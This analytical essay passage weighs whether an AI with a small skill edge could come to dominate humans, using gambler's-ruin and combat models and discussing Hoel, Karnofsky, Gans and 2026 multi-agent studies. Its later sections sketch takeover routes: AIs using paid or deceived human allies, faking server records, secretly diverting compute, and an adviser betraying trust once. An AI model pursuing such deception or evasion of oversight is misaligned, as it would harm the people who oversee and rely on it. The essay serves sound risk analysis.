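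So the factors of nine and three are not reliable measures of how numbers trade off against quality. Large armies rarely have all their troops in action at once, and Fain concluded that tactics had an important influence on results. Good tactics can also change which equation is more accurate, for example by drawing a larger army into a narrow pass where it can't use its numbers.

Fights between animal groups also suggest that both numbers and skill matter. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) analysed 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses. The strongest influences on victory were the number of males in a group and the age of its oldest male. Age may have mattered because older males had more experience of fighting.

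### How rivals can stop a small lead from growing

These models assume that the losing side keeps doing the same thing until it has nothing left. A thinking opponent has other options, the simplest of which is to copy whatever works.

Suppose the party with 10 of 100 units keeps its 52% edge for only 100 contests, after which its rival has learned its methods and the contests are even. Each of the first 100 contests adds at most 0.04 units on average, so the party enters the even phase with an average of at most 14 units. In even contests, a party's chance of winning everything equals its share of the units, so this party wins everything at most 14% of the time, compared with 55% if it keeps its edge throughout. If copying takes 500 contests, the limit is 30%. To be decisive, a small lead therefore has to last for many contests, or the leader has to keep finding new advantages as rivals copy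 the old ones.

Rivals can also join forces. In gambler's ruin it makes no difference whether the other 90 units belong to one opponent or ten, but under the square law, combining can reverse the outcome. A force of 150 that meets two equally effective forces of 100, one after the other, beats the first with about 112 survivors and the second with 50. If the two forces combine, they win with about 132 left. The force of 150 therefore needs the strategic skill to keep its opponents apart.

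Coalitions have often failed to form in time, and those that form may fight less well than their numbers suggest. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reports that larger groups of animals usually win fights, but vervet monkeys are an exception. Larger vervet groups are more spread out, and spread-out groups are less likely to win. In the paper's mathematical model, coordination problems like this can entirely cancel the advantage of numbers.

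A losing side can also refuse to play. Pontiggia requires her players to stake at least one unit, because otherwise both could stake nothing forever and the game would never progress. She calls that outcome "trivial" and "uninteresting", but it could be the best one available to a country that is slowly losing to a cleverer rival. A company that is losing customers doesn't have this option.

Finally, a change in the rules can remove the advantage. Pontiggia suggests that her penalty could represent a state agency that reduces a speculator's chance of winning. If a new rule cut the 52% party's chance in each contest to 48%, its chance of winning everything when starting with 10 units would fall from 55% to about 0.04%. The opponents can make such a change without matching the party's skill, but only while they still control the rules.

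Gambler's ruin also leaves out an effect that favours the leader, which is that winnings often help with the next contest. The conquistadors, for example, used each victory to recruit allies. The model also assumes that contests take place one after another. If a party could enter every unit it owned in a separate contest at the same time, a 52% chance of winning each would increase its holdings by 4% a round on average, doubling them about every 18 rounds. Its rivals would then have much less time to copy it.

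A party that expects resistance as it grows may still do best with small steps. Dubins (1998) showed that small stakes remain best in games of this kind as long as the chance of winning never falls below one half.

### Positions that no intelligence could win

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2021) argues that an AI would face a hopeless position however clever it was. He supposes an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at everything humans do. In an ordinary game of chess, it would beat or at least draw with the best human players, but if it started with only its king and pawns, even a casual player would beat it. In StarCraft, Hoel thinks great human players would probably win consistently with a 30-second head start.

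Hoel argues that we overrate intelligence because we usually judge it in contests where everything else is equal. Stories also mislead us, because writers always give the clever hero a way out. In the real world there is often no way out, and thinking harder won't create one. Hoel imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation on Earth. He compares it to a game of StarCraft in which the AI has a single unit and humanity's bases cover the whole map. He argues that no strategy wins this game consistently, and that an intelligent AI would know that.

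Hoel is right that some positions, like the one in his chess example, are lost whatever a player does, but a large lead in skill can make up for a modest loss of material. Chess engines built to play with missing pieces have beaten grandmasters at fast chess after giving up a knight.

Hoel's conclusion about the world also depends on how much is staked on each contest. Suppose an AI holds one unit in a million and wins 52% of contests. If it must stake all it can each time, its chance of ending with everything is about 2 in a million, which is as hopeless as Hoel says. If it can compete for one unit at a time, its chance is about 8%, almost the same as if it had started with one unit in a hundred. But winning everything this way would take about 25 million contests, which would give humanity many opportunities to notice and respond. In Hoel's StarCraft example, humanity can send all its forces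 against one unit as soon as the game starts, whereas in reality humans would first have to recognise the AI as an opponent and agree to act against it.

A reader of Hoel's essay made a related point about the word "consistently". Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great both got into a position to conquer much of the world, although each inherited a great deal. An 8% chance of winning is far from consistent, but it would be an alarming risk for everybody else. The same reader thought an AI could influence a society with nudges even if it couldn't predict the result in detail. But the reader doubted it would want to conquer the world when making itself safe would be much easier.

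Another reader objected that an AI may never need to fight. People could hand it one decision after another because it decides better than they do, until they depended on it as they now depend on electricity. If it then turned out to have aims of its own, humans would be in the unwinnable position. This is a stronger reply than the appeal to Genghis Khan, because it doesn't require the AI to win against united opposition. But the AI's success would then depend on human choices as well as its skill.

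### A slightly better opponent

The 2026 essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* reaches the opposite conclusion from Hoel's, without assuming AI has extraordinary powers. It argues that an AI could take control from humans, and would probably kill them, if it were only slightly but consistently better at making decisions than any combination of humans opposing it. Small advantages would compound, so humans would lose power fairly quickly.

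The author's main example is the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five compete. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has a little over 2,000. According to the essay, a player who gains 1,500 points raises their team's odds of winning from even to about 3 to 1. The best players are about eight such steps above the average, and tripling the odds eight times gives 6,561 to 1. The author thinks even this figure is too low, because experts have removed the mistakes that a weaker opponent could exploit.

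But the odds of 6,561 to 1 come from the gap between an average player and the best in the world. A lead of one step gives odds of 3 to 1, so a slightly better player still loses a quarter of the games. The example also gives both teams an equal start, which Hoel says makes skill look more important than it is.

Repeated contests support the essay's conclusion better. A party that wins 75% of one-unit contests and starts with 10 of 100 units ends up with all 100 more than 99.99% of the time. If it starts with a single unit, it still does so about two times in three. But this requires opponents to keep playing on the same terms, and the essay gives little reason to expect that. Its author defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. By that definition, a more intelligent AI is automatically in control, but we couldn't call it more intelligent until we had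 seen it win.

### What to look for in a real contest

Hoel's argument fits a conflict that consists of a few large contests, and the essay's fits one that consists of many small ones. Some features that people can observe in advance help to show which kind a real conflict is:

- How often the parties compete. Traders compete thousands of times a year, while a country may hold a national election only once in four or five years.
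- How much one defeat costs. A shop that loses a customer can try to win the next one, but a government that loses its capital may not get a second chance.
- Whether the results are independent. A hundred loans to different industries in different countries are many small bets, but a hundred loans to one mining town are close to a single large one.
- How quickly rivals can see and copy a better method. A new product is on public display, while a trading firm can keep its methods secret for years.
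- Whether the opponents can bring their full strength to one place. Separate companies usually respond to a newcomer one by one, whereas an army under a single command can concentrate against it.
- Who can stop the contest or change its rules, and whether they would still have that power after a run of defeats.

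## Would an AI have numbers, institutions and time of its own?

Hoel's losing player is a lone agent facing every nation on Earth. An AI need not be alone, because anyone with enough computers can run many copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposes that AI systems are about as capable as people and that for some reason they work together to overthrow humanity. He argues that they could win without being cleverer than their opponents, because they could come to outnumber humans and control more resources.

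If neither side is more skilled, the term a × s in the first section's model is zero, so Readings A and B give the same chance of prevailing. A resource term of about 2.9 then gives a 95% chance. People who think humans won mainly through resources therefore have to ask whether AI could get those resources too.

### How many copies could run?

Developers need far more computation to train a model than to run it. If they later spend the same amount of computation on running copies, then

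number of copies that can run for a year = training computation / (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need. He assumes a system that arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train, and uses 10^14 operations a second for each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computation used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A copy that ran day and night would work about 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as long as a full-time employee.

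If each copy needs ten times as much computation to match a person, the count falls to about 32 million. But Karnofsky treats his figure only as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could do research that lets more of them run on each machine.

But copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n copies estimates how likely a rival is to fight, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. If c is 0.5, averaging the estimates of a million copies is about as accurate as averaging two independent estimates. Copies are therefore much more useful for dividing up a large job than for correcting each other's judgment. Their similarity also helps an opponent, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the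 rest.

### Teams that prove theorems

Large numbers are of little use without organisation. Human institutions let people divide work, combine the results and keep what they learn. In 2026, teams of AI agents did all three on some very large mathematical projects.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff spent 24 days directing dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They produced about 43.1 million lines of code and had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments. A month earlier, Anthropic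 had announced that dozens of agents running its Claude model had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years.

People still set the goals and much of the structure. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 human contributors and publish the initial blueprint they gave the agents. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents used software called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build it, the software organizes mathematical statements in a single tree, linked by proofs. It tracks which theorems depend on which others, so people and agents can work on different branches at the same time.

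Lean makes large numbers of agents unusually valuable. If an agent has a 20% chance of proving a statement at each attempt, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts works is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, and checking them in Lean shows which ones worked. But if twenty agents each propose a strategy for a trade dispute and four are good, there is no comparable way to pick out those four.

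Lean also removes most of the need for agents to trust one another. Once Lean has verified a proof, any agent can build on the theorem without knowing anything about the agent that proved it. By contrast, a strategist who relies on a colleague's judgment that an ally is loyal may not discover that the judgment was wrong until the ally changes sides.

### Teams that get in each other's way

Without a structure like this, teams of agents often do worse than a single agent. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared teams with a single agent that received all the information at once. Teams of two lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of fifty lost between 80% and 100% on the harder tasks. The agents often collected nearly all the information they needed but failed to combine it.

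It is unclear how hard such failures are to fix. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested pairs of models on tasks that either could have solved alone. The models invented facts and failed to ask each other for missing information, but a simple fix helped, which suggests that they lacked good conversational habits rather than ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes a less hopeful 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who examined seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and found that the gains over a single agent were often minimal. About 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the system, for example with ambiguous roles, and about 37% came from breakdowns between agents. Cemri and colleagues thought that better instructions would not be enough. The mathematical projects suggest that a good plan and a strict checker can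 overcome many of these problems, at least where such a checker exists.

More capable models do not always cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise the whole group's revenue in a game where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved their behaviour, and explicit rules for cooperation roughly doubled the results of cooperative but less able models. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), most models scored about 6% in both easy and hard settings, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

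Karnofsky's argument depends most on whether AI systems working for different people would coordinate. He doubts that a balance of power between AIs would protect humanity, because their combined strength is what matters if they are willing to cooperate against humans. *Worse Together* (2026) tested five leading models in 77 scenarios, such as sharing a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Groups of agents that each served a different user got worse results than a single agent serving everybody. In one set of scenarios, the single agent fulfilled a user's request about twice as often. The agents in groups stalled, overrode each other's actions and made false claims.

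The experiment isn't a direct test of whether AIs could conspire, because these agents were trying to do ordinary work for their users. But if they have trouble sharing a calendar, a worldwide secret alliance between them looks difficult for now. The result also gives people a reason to put one AI in charge of everything, which would make coordination between AIs unnecessary. Human organisations also lose a lot to meetings and misunderstandings, so a team of agents could perform far worse than a single well-informed agent and still outperform a government ministry.

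### Passing on what one copy learns

Patel's earlier essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes how a more mature AI organisation might work. He imagines a central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It sends out specialised copies of itself to manage products, review code and talk to customers, then absorbs what they have learned. Unlike today's executives, it would not depend on filtered reports or on employees who need years of training, because its copies could pass on skills directly. Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

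Copying of this kind would remove one of the main weaknesses of cumulative culture. In Henrich's model, α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short. Exact copies would have an α of zero, so even a tiny group would never lose a skill the way the Polar Inuit did. But improvements in the model come from β, the variation between copies, which would also be zero, so skill would never change. To improve, AI systems would need to try different strategies and work out which ones had succeeded, and judging success in strategy is hard for them for the same reasons it is hard for people.

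Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's existing knowledge and at coordinating, so the importance of culture may not protect humans much. However, she notes that some knowledge is not written down, and people pick it up by copying habits or use it unknowingly when they run a factory somebody else designed.

### How much time does fast thinking save?

Humans had tens of thousands of years to spread, improve their tools and recover from mistakes. An AI could try to make up for a shorter history by thinking faster. Patel suggests that Google might one day spend $100 billion a year on computation for its AI chief executive, buying "millions of subjective hours of strategic planning". In five minutes, the AI might compare a thousand alternatives to a planned acquisition.

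The benefit depends on how much of a job consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a share f of the time and an AI does it k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If k is 100, a job that is 90% thinking gets done about nine times as fast, but one that is half thinking only about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thought would raise these figures only to ten and two. Grace gives medicine as a field where thinking isn't the main bottleneck. Much of strategy also consists of waiting for things like an election, a harvest or an ally's reply.

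Copies of an AI could gain some kinds of experience quickly by working in parallel. If a million copies each spent a day negotiating, they could pool more than 2,700 years of experience. They would learn a great deal about how people bargain, but nothing about how an agreement holds up after ten years. An AI can also learn from the past by reading. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker takes in about 2 million tokens of text a year, so a trillion tokens of training data would equal half a million years of a worker's reading. But written accounts of wars and negotiations often leave out what the participants knew and why a plan worked.

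### What people could refuse to give

An AI with many copies, good organisation and fast thought would still lack most of what people get from belonging to a society. Grace points out that a person's power depends heavily on whether they have a job, money, citizenship or high office. People may choose not to let AI systems own property, vote or enforce contracts. They don't need to pay an AI to motivate it, so the income from its work will probably go to its owner. Its discoveries will probably be sold too, which adds to the technology available to everyone instead of giving the AI technology that only it has.

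Distrust is another disadvantage for AIs. An employer who can't tell what an AI wants has a reason to prefer a person with good tools, even if the AI would do the job slightly better. But Grace sees a risk that persuasive AIs could talk people out of this caution, for instance by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

Owners' control also reduces how much AI labour serves the AIs' own aims. Grace notes that this is the amount that matters, and most AI labour might go into the tasks people assign. But even a small diverted share could be large in total. If each of Karnofsky's 317 million copies secretly spent 1% of its time on a shared plan, that would equal more than 3 million copies working on it full time.

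Karnofsky expects AIs to get around these restrictions with human help. Allies they had paid, deceived or threatened could rent servers and buy property for them, and the authorities might not notice because the official owner would be human. AIs might also fake the records of what a company's servers were doing. Once they had a safe base, they could build up money, weapons and more allies until attacking them became too dangerous. Keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't necessarily help, because anyone who could rent enough computers could create many more.

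Each of these steps is possible, but the AIs would have to complete several of them without an ally confessing or an auditor finding the servers. Like Cortés, they would be most vulnerable before they had their first strong partners. But withholding access works only if most people do it. A company that gives its AI a bank account and wide powers keeps the extra profit, while everyone shares the risk. The same problem often stopped states from uniting against a conqueror, although a government can solve it within its own borders by passing a law.

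### AI advice on the human side

Humans would also have AI, so Barak and Edelman compare a planning AI with AI-assisted humans. They think most of AI's power will come from systems whose output people can judge straight away, such as a design or a piece of software, and people could use these systems against an AI with long-term plans of its own. For example, the systems could help people write software with mathematical proofs that it lacks certain security holes. The proof projects of 2026 make this more plausible, and such software would remove some of the weaknesses that Karnofsky's AIs would exploit.

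AI advice could also improve weak human strategy. Many of the failures described earlier are the kind an adviser could catch, such as badly calibrated forecasts, ignored warnings and wars without a Plan B. Before an invasion, a cabinet could ask an AI which countries might join the other side and how likely each is to do so. The weaker human strategy is now, the more such advice could improve it.

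AI advice to humans could raise the bar for dominance, as the first section's invented numbers illustrate. Under Reading A, with equal resources, an AI with a lead of 1 over the best human groups has a 92% chance of prevailing. If AI advice closes half of that gap, the AI's lead falls to 0.5 and its chance to 78%. To have a 95% chance, it would then need a lead of 2.4 over unaided humans instead of 1.2. If advice closes 80% of the gap, the AI would need a lead of 5.9. This exceeds the 4 units of headroom in the earlier example, so the AI could no longer dominate by skill alone.

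This works only if the advisers are on the humans' side. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs that people turn to for help are part of the conspiracy, so relying on them would make matters worse. People also have to follow good advice, and Gooen observed that organisations often ignore good advice they already have.

Grace lists three advantages that an independent AI would keep over a person with AI tools. First, developers might be unable to build an equally good tool that has no aims of its own. Second, an agent that knows the final goal can take it into account at every step, whereas a tool is given only its part of the job. Third, using a tool takes time, so people who can multiply in their heads do it more often than people who have to fetch a calculator. But the delay hardly matters for a large financial decision, and Grace thinks the same is probably true of other large, important tasks.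 Acting alone would therefore help an AI more in a fast-moving crisis than in planning a ten-year policy.

A rival AI could also copy people's improvements, such as a government's better way of combining forecasts or organising its advisers. Patel's essay suggests that AI organisations would be better than human ones at copying what works. A successful company can't reproduce itself, because its culture and skills belong to particular people, but an AI firm could copy an entire successful team and assign the copies to a thousand projects. An AI could not copy a government's legal authority or its citizens' loyalty in the same way.

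People may stop being useful partners to AI, as seems to have happened in chess. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. A person can still match the best program by playing every move it suggests, but then the program is making the decisions.

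### Why subordinates matter

An AI that leads people has to get them to carry out its plans. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explores this with a mathematical model of a company. A strategist forms a view about the best decision. It can either impose that view or recommend it to the manager responsible, who follows the recommendation with probability ρ. If the strategist is right with probability a and the manager alone is right with probability m, a recommendation leads to the right decision with probability

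ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × m

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a company's managers are right 60% of the time. If the managers follow the AI's advice 80% of the time, the company makes the right decision 84% of the time. If they follow it only 40% of the time, this falls to 72%, and the company loses more than half of the AI's advantage. A strategist can also help by making different decisions fit together. In one of Gans's examples, a strategist who knows less about shop design than the responsible manager still improves the result by matching the shops to the market the company has chosen.

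Gans presumes that managers will trust an AI more on questions with plenty of data, such as supply chains, than on judgments such as whether to enter a new market. He acknowledges that this contrast comes from stereotypes about people and machines. If he is right, human subordinates would limit an AI most in the decisions that matter most for dominance, such as whom to fight and whom to trust. But an AI could explain its reasoning to every manager at once, which no human chief executive can do, and subordinates who were copies of the AI would be much less likely to disagree with it.

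In the model, formal authority becomes less useful as managers follow advice more often. If ρ is 1, the decision is the same whether the AI commands or recommends. Gans offers this as practical guidance for companies, but it also supports Hoel's reader, who worried that people could give up control by relying on AI for one decision after another. An official who always accepts an AI's recommendation still has the legal right to decide but has no effect on what happens.

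Following advice is less dangerous if people can check it. Barak and Edelman think people often can, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took generations of scientists to discover, but undergraduates can now learn it. Barak and Edelman also doubt that a sensible board would follow a strategy its AI could not explain. This is reassuring for a price cut meant to raise market share, because the board can see within months whether it worked. But a plan for the next ten years may have a clear explanation and still depend on predictions that nobody can check. An AI adviser could also earn trust by giving excellent advice for years, then mislead people only once, on the decision that mattered most to its goals.

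### Winning by ordinary competition

Control could also shift without a conspiracy, through ordinary commerce, where Patel expects automated firms to win. In an earlier essay, he explains why such firms might grow very large. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organising some work internally is cheaper than buying it on the market. If AI workers can share everything they know at almost no expense, a firm has reason to do more of its work itself. Patel doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy, since a company still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good, and a very large one can lose touch with its customers.

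Commerce also consists of many small contests, so a small advantage can add up. If automated firms began with 1% of the economy and grew by 20% a year while the rest grew by 2%, they would make up half of it after about 28 years. Governments would have plenty of time to respond with taxes or limits, but a response might never seem urgent at any single moment, and a country that restricted its automated firms could fall behind one that didn't. A reader of Patel's essay objected that firms need customers, and that people who have lost their jobs to AI may have little to spend.

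Automated firms could succeed without AI becoming dominant, because people could still own the firms and collect the profits. Patel thinks this arrangement could break down because the AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". Shareholders could dismiss managers they distrusted, but they might need another AI to tell them when to do so.
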